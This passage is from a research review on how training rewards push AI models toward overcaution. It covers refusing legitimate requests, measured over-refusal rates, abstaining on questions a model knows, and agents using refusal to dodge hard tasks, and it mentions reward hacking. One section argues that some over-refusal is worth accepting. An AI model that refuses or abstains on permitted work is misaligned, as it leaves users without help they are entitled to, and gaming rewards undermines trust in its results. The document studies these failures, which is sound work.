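An obvious remedy is to reward each turn separately. The researchers tried this, using a second model to score every turn, but training collapsed after only 30 steps. They attribute the collapse to reward hacking, in which a model learns to score well without doing the task well. The experiment is weak evidence against rewarding turns in general, because the formula as printed adds the score to the ratio of the turn's probabilities under the new and old policies instead of to the advantage. That alone could make training unstable.

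The successful method, Dr. MAMR, makes three changes. It removes the averaging over turns. It adds a term to the advantage for how much each message influences the next, averaged over similar messages from other attempts to make the estimate more reliable. Finally, it lets the reasoner discard its earlier work and start again. A restart earns a reward if ignoring the earlier work makes a correct final answer more likely or a wrong one less likely.

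With a 7-billion-parameter model, the average score on seven mathematics benchmarks was 52.0% for ReMA, 55.1% for a single model trained alone and 58.4% for Dr. MAMR. Both agents' influence grew during training. The researchers also removed each change in turn:

| Training method | AIME24 | AMC23 | Gaokao2023en | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReMA | 13.3% | 50.0% | 57.9% | 42.6% |
| Dr. MAMR | 20.0% | 62.5% | 65.2% | 52.3% |
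| Dr. MAMR with averaging over turns | 13.3% | 55.0% | 63.6% | 47.9% |
| Dr. MAMR without the influence term | 13.3% | 52.5% | 63.4% | 45.3% |
| Dr. MAMR without restarts | 16.7% | 57.5% | 63.9% | 50.6% |

Removing the influence term hurt performance the most overall, so correcting the averaging was not enough. AIME24 has only 30 problems, and the largest difference on it was two problems. The results on OlympiadBench, a much larger set, are more convincing.

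### A cautious tennis player

Caution can also be the right thing to learn. In *Learning Tennis Strategy Through Curriculum-Based Dueling Double Deep Q-Networks*, Mohan (2025) trained an agent to choose shots in a simulated tennis match. The agent returned 93–95% of serves with a defensive block, compared with roughly 20–30% for professionals. In rallies, it played a defensive lob 60–63% of the time. It still won 98.2% of 500 matches against an opponent of medium skill, and 98–100% in smaller tests at five difficulty levels.

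Mohan calls this a defensive bias and attributes it partly to a reward that penalizes losing a point more than it rewards winning one. But the final reward was +1 for winning a point and −1 for losing one, with bonuses for some wins and a smaller penalty for aggressive errors.

The simulator's published odds allow a more direct test of whether blocking was sensible. The last column below assumes that the agent lobs throughout any rally that follows, and leaves out adjustments for fatigue and pressure.

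| Return | Wins at once | Loses at once | Rally continues | Chance of winning the point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block | 9% | 6% | 85% | 55.4% |
| Neutral | 14% | 10% | 76% | 55.5% |
| Aggressive | 20% | 18% | 62% | 53.8% |

Blocking was a sound choice in this simulator because it is about as good as a neutral return and better than an aggressive one. The agent also took risks when serving. It used the flat wide serve 88–92% of the time, even though that serve has the highest chance of losing the point as well as the highest chance of winning it at once. An agent that had only learned to avoid errors would have used the safer kick serve.

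The lobs are harder to justify, because an agent that always lobs wins about 54.5% of rallies, compared with about 56.3% for one that always plays neutral shots. But the reward also gave a bonus of 0.05 for every shot that kept a rally going. Including this bonus and the adjustments for aggressive shots, the average reward per rally is about 0.50 with lobs, 0.45 with aggressive shots and 0.39 with neutral ones. The agent used lobs most often, then aggressive shots, then neutral ones. Its lobbing was therefore a good response to the reward but not quite the best way to win points.

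These strategies might not work against a person. The simulated opponent never adapts, so the agent loses nothing by being predictable, and the simulator only roughly represents where the players stand.

Other agents in the project were cautious and lost. When the penalty for losing a point was 5, an early agent blocked 87% of the time and played in a style that Mohan says guaranteed defeat. Another, trained with a simpler algorithm, chose the lob for 75.5% of its decisions and won one match in 100. Caution alone can't explain these defeats under the published odds, but the early agents may have faced different odds because Mohan rewrote the simulator during the project. Still, the successful agent blocked more often than the early one that lost, so how often an agent takes a cautious action is weak evidence of whether it is trapped.

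Agents that trained against an opponent of skill 0.50 from the start are the project's clearest sign of an early-failure trap. They stalled at a 15% win rate after 1,500 matches, and Mohan reports that their policies collapsed into defensive play. The successful agent started against an opponent of skill 0.40, which gave it early wins to learn from, and faced one of skill 0.50 only after 1,200 matches.

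## Refusal as the safe answer in harmlessness training

Harmlessness training teaches a language model not to help with dangerous or abusive requests. The model can refuse any request, and graders can hardly call a refusal harmful, so refusing avoids the penalty for a bad result, much as waiting does for the warehouse robot. But the robot was also rewarded for delivering its parcel. If graders look only at harm, a model gets no extra reward for a useful answer, so refusing everything is one of the best policies available, even for a very capable model.

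### Why refusing scores well

Training usually starts with a person or an AI model comparing two replies to the same request and picking the better one. A preference model learns to predict these choices, and its score for each reply is the reward in reinforcement learning.

If graders judge only harm, they rate complying with a harmful request far below refusing it. When a request only sounds harmful, they may still mark down an answer for a careless detail, but they have no grounds for marking down a refusal. Their judgments also don't record that a user with a legitimate question got no answer.

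The table below is a worked example with 100 requests on sensitive subjects, 20 of them harmful. A harmful answer scores −9 and a refusal scores 0. A useful answer to a harmless request scores 0 if graders judge only harm and +1 if they also judge helpfulness.

| Policy | Total if only harm counts | Total if help also counts |
|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | −180 | −100 |
| Refuse everything | 0 | 0 |
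| Judge each request, correctly 90% of the time | −18 | +54 |
| Judge every request correctly | 0 | +80 |

When scoring counts only harm, a model that refuses every request does as well as one that judges every request correctly, and better than one that judges most of them correctly. If helpfulness also counts, the model that is usually correct scores higher than the one that always refuses, but a larger penalty for harm can reverse this. If a harmful answer scored below −36, refusing everything would again beat a model that judges 90% of requests correctly.

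### Evasive assistants in 2022 and 2023

The problem appeared in some of the first chat assistants, including one that Anthropic built from a model with 52 billion parameters and described in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022). Crowdworkers talked to the models and chose between two replies at each turn. In conversations about ordinary tasks, they chose the more helpful and honest reply. In a separate exercise, they tried to provoke harmful replies and chose the more harmful one, so that Anthropic could train the assistant to avoid such replies.

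Early in the project, many of the trained models gave the same exaggerated response to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy whenever a user expressed any displeasure. The researchers concluded that they had trained too hard for harmlessness and not hard enough for helpfulness. A reply like "I can't answer that" was probably enough for a very good harmlessness score, and learning to recognise harmful requests is easier than learning to be helpful. Consistent with this explanation, the model's harmlessness scores had reached the top of the range in the human comparison data, while its helpfulness scores were still in the ordinary part of the range.

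Asking workers for the more harmful reply had made things worse, because the model learned from the data what to avoid but got little guidance on how to respond well to a harmful request. The team wanted the model to act somewhat like a hostage negotiator, explaining why a request was harmful and perhaps talking the person out of it. As a partial remedy, they included more helpfulness prompts in training.

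Bai and colleagues also measured how strongly helpfulness and harmlessness conflict. They trained preference models on 42,000 comparisons, in mixtures that ranged from all helpfulness to all harmlessness. A model trained on only one kind did significantly worse than chance on the other, so it tended to score the reply that people had rejected higher. Training on both kinds largely solved this, especially for large models. Raising the weight on harmlessness tenfold lowered accuracy on helpfulness by 7.4% in a model with 13 million parameters, but by only 1.5% in one with 52 billion. The researchers suggest that larger models may be better at separating reasonable requests from harmful ones. If so, part of the conflict comes from models' difficulty in telling these requests apart, not from the goals themselves.

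Later that year, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) set out in *Constitutional AI* to train an assistant that was harmless without being evasive. They traced the earlier evasiveness to crowdworkers, whose choices had rewarded it. In the new method, a model criticised its own harmful replies using a short list of written principles, revised them, and was then trained on the revisions. A model then compared pairs of replies using the same principles, producing 182,831 harmlessness comparisons without human labels. People still supplied the helpfulness comparisons.

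The resulting assistant was "virtually never evasive" and usually explained its objections. For the evaluation, the researchers told crowdworkers to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless replies. Under this rule, the harmlessness ratings of an assistant trained on the older human data fell late in its training, and the team suspected that it was becoming more evasive. This would fit a learned strategy, but the team inferred the change from the ratings. The rule also favoured the new assistant, because the older data had taught the other one to be evasive, which the crowdworkers now marked down. Models trained too long with the new method could still fall back on a safe formula, answering most provocations with boilerplate such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for".

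In *Llama 2* (2023), Meta researchers measured how refusals grew with the amount of safety data. They trained six versions of a chat model on the same set of about 900,000 helpfulness examples, and varied the share of about 100,000 safety examples from 0% to 100%. More safety data greatly improved the average safety score and barely changed the average helpfulness score. But it also produced more false refusals, which are refusals of legitimate requests over irrelevant safety concerns. With all the safety data, the false refusal rate was only about 0.05% on ordinary prompts, but much higher on 210 borderline prompts that merely looked dangerous, such as a request for a recipe for "Christmas Crack", a sweet. An average over ordinary prompts can therefore hide almost all of the problem.

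One test prompt asked for jokes for a comedy roast. The versions trained with up to 10% of the safety data wrote some, the version with 25% objected and then wrote milder ones, and the versions with 50% and 100% wrote none. Another prompt asked the model to play a woman who calls pineapple on pizza "an abomination", and invited her out for a slice. The version with all the safety data declined and objected to the word. Safety scores alone barely separated this refusal from a friendly reply by the 25% version, since Meta's scoring models rated them 0.70 and 0.74. For helpfulness, the refusal scored 0.04 and the friendly reply 0.91.

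For its next generation of models, Meta tracked false refusals alongside safety violations and added borderline requests to the training data to teach the models to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). The 8-billion-parameter model needed a larger share of safety data than the 70-billion-parameter model to be comparably safe, which again suggests that small models have more trouble making this distinction.

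### Telling judgment from blanket refusal

An over-refusal test gives a model harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones and counts how many it refuses. XSTest (Röttger et al., 2023) includes questions such as how to kill a computer process. OR-Bench has the same aim and is much larger.

A low refusal rate on these harmless prompts is little evidence by itself that a model can tell them from harmful ones, since a model that answers everything scores 0%. XSTest therefore also includes harmful prompts, so a question about killing a process has a counterpart about killing a person. Suppose one model refuses 95% of both kinds, another refuses 5% of both, and a third refuses 95% of the harmful prompts and 5% of the harmless ones. Only the third model distinguishes between them, but a test with only one kind of prompt would give it the same score as one of the others.

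The refusal rate also depends heavily on the prompts. *FalseReject* (2025) compares eight older models on five sets of prompts. On average, they refused 6.2% of the prompts from OR-Bench, 12.1% from XSTest and 40.7% from FalseReject's own test. Two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, each refused 8.8% of the XSTest prompts, but on the FalseReject test Llama refused 48.1% and Qwen refused 22.8%.

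Paired tests can show which kinds of training damage a model's judgment. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) reports on versions of Llama 3.1 8B trained on either bare refusals or explanations of why a request was harmful. After training on 256 bare refusals, the model answered 48% of XSTest's safe prompts, and after 2,048 it answered only 16%. When trained on explanations alone, it answered 71% with either 256 or 1,024 examples. Both kinds of training kept the rate of harmful answers at 6% or less on two sets of harmful prompts, so most of the over-refusal in this experiment added very little safety.

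*Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026), which covers six models and 7,664 prompts from ten public collections, describes the classic over-refusal test sets as close to saturated. Many current models do so well on these older sets that they can no longer be used to separate good models from better ones.

*AOR-Bench* (2026) tested models that listen to audio, and found that Qwen3-Omni refused 48.8% of the harmless queries and MiMo-V2-Omni refused 45.4%. Average refusal rates fell for every model when the researchers also described the background in writing. The models had apparently underused the context that showed a request was harmless.

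### Rates in 2026

Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, gives paired results for five models on harmful and harmless prompts. Both sets of prompts cover the same 16 policy areas and seven languages. Anthropic ran them through its API with no standing instructions, and again with the instructions the model receives on claude.ai, its consumer site.

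| Model | Harmful prompts handled safely, API | Harmful prompts handled safely, claude.ai | Harmless prompts refused, API | Harmless prompts refused, claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 94.67% | 99.53% | 0% | 0.34% |
| Opus 5 | 96.34% | 98.54% | 0.09% | 0.47% |
| Sonnet 5 | 96.67% | 99.20% | 0.59% | 1.54% |
| Fable 5 | 96.94% | 99.54% | 0.01% | 0.59% |
| Mythos 5 | 97.09% | – | 0.03% | – |

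On the API, Fable 5.1 refused none of the harmless prompts but handled the fewest harmful ones safely. Claude.ai's instructions made the same model safer and slightly more likely to refuse, with no retraining. But models also differ in judgment, since on claude.ai Sonnet 5 refused over four times as many harmless prompts as Fable 5.1 and was slightly less safe.

Earlier Claude models had low rates too. The commentary *Claude Opus 4.5 Model Card, Alignment and Safety* lists 0.23% for Opus 4.5, 0.13% for Opus 4.1 and 0.05% for Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic revises its tests between releases, so these figures don't establish a trend.

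Users get more refusals than the table shows because Anthropic tested the models without the separate classifiers that screen requests in some high-risk fields. Anthropic expects Fable 5.1's classifiers to keep blocking some harmless cybersecurity work.

### Refusal by agents that use tools

Anthropic also tests its models as coding agents, with 61 malicious requests and 61 that are harmless or have both good and bad uses. Each model attempts every request ten times. Sonnet 5 and Mythos 5 both refused 90.7% of the malicious requests, but Sonnet 5 helped with 96.9% of the others and Mythos 5 with 99.0%. Opus 5 was the most helpful, at 99.7%, but refused only 83.6% of the malicious requests. Anthropic reported in June that Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more requests it should have helped with.

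Giving a model tools can weaken its refusals. In *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026), models refused fewer harmful requests when tools were available than in plain conversation, and fewer still when asked to act through a tool. *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026) reports the same effect in models that work with images. It suggests that the harmful request becomes less prominent as tool results accumulate, and that the model focuses on reporting those results. Repeating the original request and image just before the final response restored some refusals. A model that over-refuses in conversation may therefore refuse too little as an agent, and testing it in one setting doesn't reliably predict its behavior in the other.

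An agent might also use refusal to get out of a difficult task. The grading instructions in *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026) guard against this. The agent should refuse harmful tasks at once, using a special tool, but it must not refuse a harmless task, even if errors in its other tools prevent it from finishing. In unclear cases, the grader should prefer an attempt to help.

### Scoring the answer instead of the request

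In 2025 OpenAI changed what its safety training rewarded. Its earlier models had learned to decide whether a request was acceptable and then either comply fully or refuse. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) show how this could lead a model to help too much or too little. They gave the model o3 two requests for the same details about igniting a firework compound from a distance. It fully answered the one phrased in neutral technical language and refused the blunter one.

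The new method, safe completion, teaches a model to choose between a full answer, a partial answer that leaves out dangerous detail, and a refusal that explains itself and suggests alternatives. Reinforcement learning then scores the final response as

r = h × s

where s is safety and h is helpfulness, both between 0 and 1. A severe violation of the safety policy has s = 0, and minor violations fall in between. A response can earn a high h by doing what the user asked or by serving the user's interests in another way, for example with a safe alternative.

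A seriously harmful answer scores 0 under this formula, however useful it is. A bare refusal is perfectly safe, but if its helpfulness is 0.1, it scores only 0.1. A refusal with good alternatives might score 0.6. The formula therefore rewards the model for offering something useful, which grading on harm alone did not do.

Multiplication also limits the penalty for unsafe answers, because even the most dangerous one can't score below 0. If a full answer has a helpfulness of 1 and the safe alternative 0.6, a model maximises its average reward by giving the full answer whenever the chance of a severe violation is below 40%.

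The experiments showed no general loss of safety. The cleanest comparison used two models that differed only in their safety training. The team tested them on about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT users, with four responses to each. The safe-completion model was safer when the user's intent was unclear and about as safe on clearly harmless and clearly malicious prompts. It was slightly less safe in one category, malicious requests for help with wrongdoing.

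Its safe responses were also more helpful. The gain was more than one point on a four-point scale for malicious prompts, but small for harmless and ambiguous ones. A bare refusal gets the lowest mark on this scale and a refusal with useful advice gets a higher one, so much of the gain on malicious prompts came from better refusals. Over-refusal occurs on harmless prompts, where the gain was small, so these results are only modest evidence that the method reduces it.

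Human reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's policy, compared the same two models on requests related to illegal activity. They rated 90% of the safe-completion model's responses safe, compared with 87% of the other model's. They found the safe-completion model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%.

Yuan and colleagues also compared o3 with GPT-5, which had the new training. GPT-5 was safer by 9 percentage points on ambiguous prompts and 10 on malicious ones. Graders rated the harm moderate or high in 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers to questions related to biological weapons, compared with 42.7% of o3's. GPT-5 was also more capable in other ways, so safety training may not account for the whole difference.

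*ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing body of work that likewise replaces bare refusals with explanations and safer alternatives. Developers can also target over-refusal directly, as in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026), where the model earns a reward for answering harmless prompts helpfully instead of refusing.

### Advice to do nothing

A model can answer a question and still favour inaction in its advice. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, asked a range of models to advise on moral dilemmas or to decide as a person would. In some dilemmas, a person could either break a moral rule to bring about a better outcome or do nothing. People often judge harm from acting more severely than equal harm from not acting, a tendency psychologists call omission bias.

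The preprint *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making* compares the models with a representative sample of 285 Americans on 22 dilemmas. The models showed a stronger omission bias than the people and usually endorsed inaction. But they were more altruistic than people in dilemmas that set self-interest against the common good, so they were not simply recommending the least demanding option.

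A second study found that every model except GPT-4o also tended to answer "no". Such a model might advise against reporting a colleague and, if the question is reversed, against keeping quiet. This bias can look like a preference for inaction if the questions always ask whether to act. Suppose a model favours acting 20% of the time when "yes" means acting and 60% when "no" means acting. The average of 40% shows a mild preference for inaction, and the 40-point gap shows the effect of the wording. According to PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, the models kept both biases in more realistic dilemmas, where human participants showed neither.

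Cheung and colleagues also compared models with and without fine-tuning, and concluded that the biases probably come from the fine-tuning that turns a language model into a chatbot. Harmlessness training is a plausible cause, because graders may object more readily to advice to break a rule than to advice not to act. But chatbot fine-tuning also teaches helpfulness, tone and format. To isolate the effect of harmlessness training, researchers would need models that differ only in that training, like OpenAI's matched pair.

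### The case for some over-refusal

Some over-refusal may be worth accepting, because a harmful answer can do far more damage than a needless refusal. Suppose a needless refusal costs 1, a harmful answer costs C, and a request is harmful with probability p. Refusing is better on average when

p > 1 / (1 + C)

If C is 9, meaning a harmful answer is nine times as bad as refusing a harmless request, the model should refuse when the chance of harm is above 10%. If C is 999, the threshold is 0.1%, and refusing 900 harmless requests to prevent one harmful answer is still the right choice. A value that high is reasonable for help with biological weapons, but not for jokes at a comedy roast.

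The results for Fable 5.1 give a rough estimate of how many needless refusals accompany each harmful response prevented. Compared with the bare API, the instructions on claude.ai prevented about 4.9 harmful responses per 100 harmful prompts and added 0.34 refusals per 100 harmless ones. That is about seven needless refusals for each harmful response prevented if one sensitive request in 100 is harmful, and about 70 if one in 1,000 is. Real requests differ from test prompts, and Anthropic's graders deliberately err on the strict side, so some of the "harmful" responses were attempts to make drug use less dangerous. Seventy needless refusals would be few for preventing a serious attack but many for withholding mildly risky advice.

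Anthropic makes this argument for cybersecurity. Because Fable 5.1 is better at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software, the company chose a wider safety margin, knowing that its classifiers would block some legitimate work. That includes work by people who defend computer systems, whose requests can resemble an attacker's. Fable 5.1 blocks significantly less defensive coding than Fable 5, but still more than Opus 5 or Sonnet 5.

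The harm done by a false alarm also depends on what happens to the blocked request. In some Anthropic products, an older model answers the requests that Fable's classifiers block. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a commentary on the previous release, defends this arrangement. It argues that if about 5% of a user's requests go to the older model, the realistic alternative is using the older model for every request, not using Fable without safeguards.

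## How penalties for wrong answers can teach a model to stop answering

A model can also decline a harmless question because it is unsure of the answer. Developers encourage this by giving +1 for a correct answer, −λ for a wrong one and 0 for an abstention, such as "I don't know". The penalty is meant to discourage guessing, but in some experiments it also stopped models from answering questions they almost always got right.

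### The threshold for answering

If a model has a probability p of being right, answering earns on average

p − λ(1 − p)

Abstaining earns 0, so the model should answer when

p > λ / (1 + λ)

The threshold for answering is 50% when the penalty λ is 1 and 80% when it is 4. A model that is right 70% of the time should therefore answer when λ = 1, for an average score of +0.4, but abstain when λ = 4, because answering would average −0.5. C. K. Chow published this kind of rule in 1970, for recognition systems that can reject an input instead of classifying it.

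When a test marks answers only right or wrong, λ is 0 and a guess can never lower the score. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that such grading rewards confident guessing. If a model is asked for Adam Kalai's birthday, for example, a random date has about one chance in 365 of being right, while "I don't know" always scores 0. When they asked three popular models for the title of Kalai's dissertation, none gave the correct title or year. Kalai and colleagues also show that models would make errors even if the training data had none, so cleaner data would not solve the problem. They recommend penalising wrong answers, giving abstentions zero or partial credit, and telling the model what the penalty is.

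Telling a model about the penalty is not enough to make it abstain when unsure. In *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025), Mohamadi, Wang and Li told several leading models of the time, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, what the penalty was, allowed them to abstain, and asked for the highest expected score. At a penalty of 100, a model should answer only when it is more than 99% sure. Yet as the penalty rose from 1 to 100, the models still almost never abstained, and their share of wrong answers barely changed. The researchers therefore turned to training with the penalty.

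### Why training can miss the threshold

The threshold applies to each question separately. Che and colleagues prove that a model with a separate parameter for each question would learn to follow it closely. But a language model uses the same parameters for every question, so an update that makes it less likely to answer one question can also make it less likely to answer others.

Suppose a model is given 80 hard questions, which it gets right 25% of the time, and 20 easy ones, which it gets right 95% of the time. The penalty for a wrong answer is 4.5, so answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above about 82%.

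| Policy | Score on hard questions | Score on easy questions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | −250 | +14.5 | −235.5 |
| Abstain on everything | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Answer only the easy questions | 0 | +14.5 | +14.5 |

The best policy is to answer only the easy questions. But the hard questions push the model towards abstaining about 17 times as strongly as the easy ones push it towards answering. If most of an update affects all questions alike, the model first learns to answer both kinds of question less often.

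It could then learn to answer the easy questions again, except that training slows down as answers become rare. Let P be the probability of answering, v = log(P / (1 − P)) the same quantity expressed as log-odds, and m the average score for answering. Developers usually add a KL penalty, which grows as the model's probabilities move away from those of the original model. Training then changes v in proportion to

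P(1 − P) · [m − β(v − v₀)]

where v₀ is the starting value of v and β is the strength of the KL penalty. The factor P(1 − P) is the one that slows down any agent that rarely tries, and here it multiplies the KL penalty's pull as well as the reward. It is 0.25 when P is 0.5 but only about 0.001 when P is 0.001. A model that almost never answers therefore gets hardly any push to answer the easy questions, and hardly any pull back to its original behaviour.

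The KL penalty is also too weak to prevent the initial fall. In the example, m averages about −2.4. If the model's answer rate drops from 88% to 0.1%, v falls by about 8.9. Even at β = 0.05, the top of the range that Che and colleagues consider typical, the opposing KL term is only about 0.45.

Some other common safeguards also fail. An entropy bonus, which rewards a model for keeping its choices varied, fades in the same way as the KL penalty. Discarding groups in which every attempt abstained and sampling new ones doesn't help, because the expected update per sample stays the same. Reversing the direction of the KL penalty would work better, because the reversed penalty becomes very large if the model stops doing something the original model often did, and its pull does not vanish. However, standard training methods don't use it.

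Standard GRPO can also cancel the effect of the penalty's size, because it divides each advantage by the spread of the group's scores. Suppose seven of eight attempts abstain and one answers. The answer's advantage is then +2.65 if it is right and −2.65 if it is wrong, whether the penalty is 1, 4.5 or 100. Training therefore favors answering whenever the model is more than 50% likely to be right. Under a penalty of 4.5, it pushes the model to answer questions it gets right 60% of the time, even though the penalty was supposed to discourage those answers.

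### A model that stopped answering what it knew

To test the theory, Che and colleagues built a training set much like the one in the example. On 80% of the trivia questions, the model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, was right 15–35% of the time, and on the rest it was right at least 90% of the time. The penalty for a wrong answer was 4.5. The researchers used RLOO, which does not divide by the spread, so GRPO's distortion of the penalty could not have caused the result.

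The researchers tracked the model on 500 easy questions kept out of training. In all three runs, the median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008 within ten training steps. By step 8,000 it was at most 0.00002. When they forced the model to answer, it was still right 94–97% of the time.

That average could hide questions whose answers the model had forgotten, so the researchers sampled 256 forced answers to every question at several points in training. In each run, between 432 and 461 of the 500 questions passed a strict statistical test that the model's accuracy was above the threshold at all of those points. The medians come from these questions, so lost knowledge cannot explain why the model stopped answering.

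In the control runs, which removed only the reward signal from the hard questions, the median probability of answering was 1.000 at every measurement. This is strong evidence that the reward signal from the hard questions made the model stop answering the easy ones. The gradients also matched the theory's predictions. At the end of training, the models that had stopped answering had a reward gradient of 0 on a fixed set of questions, compared with 108 in the control, and their KL penalty gradient was below 0.000000001.

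A developer who watched only the average reward could have mistaken the collapse for progress, because a model that answers nothing scores higher than one that answers everything. In two of the three runs, the average reward rose over the first measured stretch of training. In the third, the model had collapsed before that stretch ended. To catch the problem, a developer would have to track coverage, the share of questions the model attempts, on questions it is known to get right.

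The collapse may not be permanent. The researchers also trained a model with 7 billion parameters. Before training, it abstained on about half of the questions it could answer. By step 10 it had almost stopped answering, and it stayed that way for roughly 6,000 steps. Between steps 6,310 and 7,943 it started answering again, and the median probability of answering returned to 1.0. The mean reached only 0.65, so many questions remained mostly unanswered. A run of 6,000 steps would have ended before this recovery. However, this was a single run, and none of the smaller models recovered in 8,000 steps.

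Both models belong to the Qwen2.5 family, and the questions have short answers that a program can grade. The program marked some correct answers wrong, for instance when a model used an alternative name, but a manual check of 3,600 answers changed none of the conclusions. A more serious limitation is that the researchers chose the mixture of questions so that answering everything would lose points. They also made each model use its first token to decide whether to answer. The experiments show that a penalty can cause this collapse, but not how often it happens in ordinary training.

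### Learning fast enough to keep answering

Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, used another 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model but let it write "I don't know" as its final answer to a mathematics problem. The problems came from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems. Before training, the model was right on 70.1% of the problems it answered. Chow's rule then gives the penalty at which answering and abstaining are equally good:

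λ = p / (1 − p) = 0.701 / 0.299 = 2.34

The researchers trained the model for 100 steps with penalties above and below this value. Before training, the model had abstained on 2% of problems.

| Penalty | Accuracy needed for answering to pay | Problems on which the model abstained after training |
|---|---|---|
| 0.59 (a quarter of 2.34) | 37% | 1% and 3% in two runs |
| 1.9 (0.8 times 2.34) | 65% | 3% in one run |
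| 2.9 (1.25 times 2.34) | 75% | 6% in one run |
| 9.4 (four times 2.34) | 90% | At least 99% in two runs |

At the highest penalty, the model abstained even on problems it had solved in all eight attempts before training. This was the same failure as in the trivia experiment, but on a different kind of question and without a forced choice at the first token.

More surprisingly, the model kept answering in the run with a penalty of 2.9, even though answering everything lost points at the start, when it was right 70% of the time and needed 75% to break even. Its accuracy on the problems it answered passed 75% within 40 steps, after which answering gained points on average. Most of this gain in accuracy was probably real improvement rather than the result of skipping hard problems, because accuracy also rose from 71% to 79% in one of the runs with the lowest penalty, where the model hardly ever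 abstained. With the highest penalty, accuracy reached 77–80%, well short of the 90% needed, and the model stopped answering between steps 40 and 80.

So a model can escape the early-failure trap if it improves before it stops answering. The trivia model had to improve much more, from an average accuracy below 50% to a threshold of 82%. Practice probably also helps less with trivia than with arithmetic, because a model can't work out a fact it never learned.

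Bottman and Oblomkov tested this explanation more directly on logic puzzles, where the model could make a safe but unproved claim or attempt a proof that a program would check. They ran nine pairs of training runs, all with rewards that initially favoured the safe claim. One run in each pair rewarded an attempt only if the proof was valid. The other rewarded attempts at random, at the starting model's success rate, so getting better at proofs brought no extra reward. The model gave up on proofs in all nine runs with random rewards, but in five of the nine runs with checked proofs it was still attempting them on most puzzles at the end.

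This suggests starting with generous rewards for trying and making them stricter once the model has improved. On the harder puzzles, a model trained this way attempted proofs on at least 67% of the relevant ones at every evaluation. When training started with the strict rewards, attempts fell to 4–15% and recovered only partly. The equivalent for abstention would be to start with a small penalty for wrong answers and raise it as accuracy improves, but the researchers did not test this.

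Bottman and Oblomkov report that the models Mohamadi and colleagues trained abstained too often for a while under one penalty for wrong answers, and abstained on every question under a harsher one. KARL's developers found that fixed rewards for correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions locked in early over-abstention, so they separated exploration from the training stage that teaches the model when to abstain.

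### Why some models trained with penalties kept answering

A model penalized for wrong answers can learn to abstain selectively rather than stop answering altogether. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) trained models using GRPO with λ = 1. Under ordinary right-or-wrong scoring, which gives wrong answers and abstentions the same reward, abstention quickly fell to almost zero. With the penalty, the model continued to abstain on some questions. Abstaining was at a disadvantage when a group of attempts included a correct answer, and the model abstained less often in such groups as training went on.

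*TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) adjusts this method for how hard each question is for the model. It adds 1 − 2p to the advantage of each abstention, where p is the share of correct answers among the group's attempts that did not abstain. This term is +1 if every answer was wrong, 0 if half were right and −1 if all were right.

An initial version put the adjustment into the reward itself. On hard questions, this raised the group's average reward, which reduced the advantage of the rare correct answers. Average accuracy was 66.3%, compared with 67.1% for the TruthRL reward. Adding the adjustment later, to the advantage, avoids this side effect.

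Pan and colleagues criticise the TruthRL reward for fixing the threshold for answering at 50%. But their own adjustment also changes sign when half the answers are right, so it strengthens the incentive to answer above that same threshold and the incentive to abstain below it. It could help prevent a model from learning to abstain on everything, because it discourages abstention on easy questions. But it can't get a model that already always abstains to start answering again, because it has no effect when every attempt in a group abstains.

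With Llama 3.1 8B, TIAR had a better F1 score for abstention than TruthRL on 17 of 31 test sets. F1 is high only if a model abstains when it should and rarely when it shouldn't. A margin this small after a single training run is weak evidence of an improvement. But both methods kept useful accuracy, so neither model had stopped answering.

The training conditions probably explain the difference from the trivia experiment. TruthRL and TIAR both use a penalty of 1, so answering everything loses points only if the model is wrong more than half the time. Che and colleagues think it plausible that the selected questions and supporting documents in such training keep accuracy above 50%, but nobody has reported a direct test. In their simulations, a penalty of 1 and an average accuracy of 55% caused no collapse. GRPO's distortion turns every penalty into 1, so it has no effect on a penalty that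 is already 1. Pan and colleagues trained for only 20 steps on 656 questions, but the trivia model collapsed within ten steps, so the short training doesn't obviously explain the difference.

A penalty of 1 can still be too high for some sets of questions. AA-Omniscience, a difficult knowledge test, uses the same +1, −1 and 0 scoring. When it launched in 2025, only three of more than 36 leading models scored above zero, and the rest gave at least as many wrong answers as right ones. Che and colleagues calculate that training those models on such questions would initially push them towards abstaining, if they already abstain when their confidence is low.

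### Separate rewards for unanswerable questions

Some questions have no answer for anyone, such as a mathematics problem that never defines one of its variables. If developers label these questions in advance, they can reward abstention on them and penalise it everywhere else. Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026), in *Abstain-R1*, use the following rewards:

| Response | Answerable question | Unanswerable question |
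|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | +1 | – |
| Wrong or invented answer | 0 | 0 |
| "I don't know" | −1 | +0.3 |
| "I don't know", with a correct account of what is missing | −1 | +1 |

The model isn't given the labels, so it has to estimate whether a question is answerable. Suppose it has a 60% chance of solving a problem if the problem is answerable. If it can explain what is missing, it should abstain when the chance that the problem is unanswerable exceeds about 62%. If it can't, the threshold rises to about 84%.

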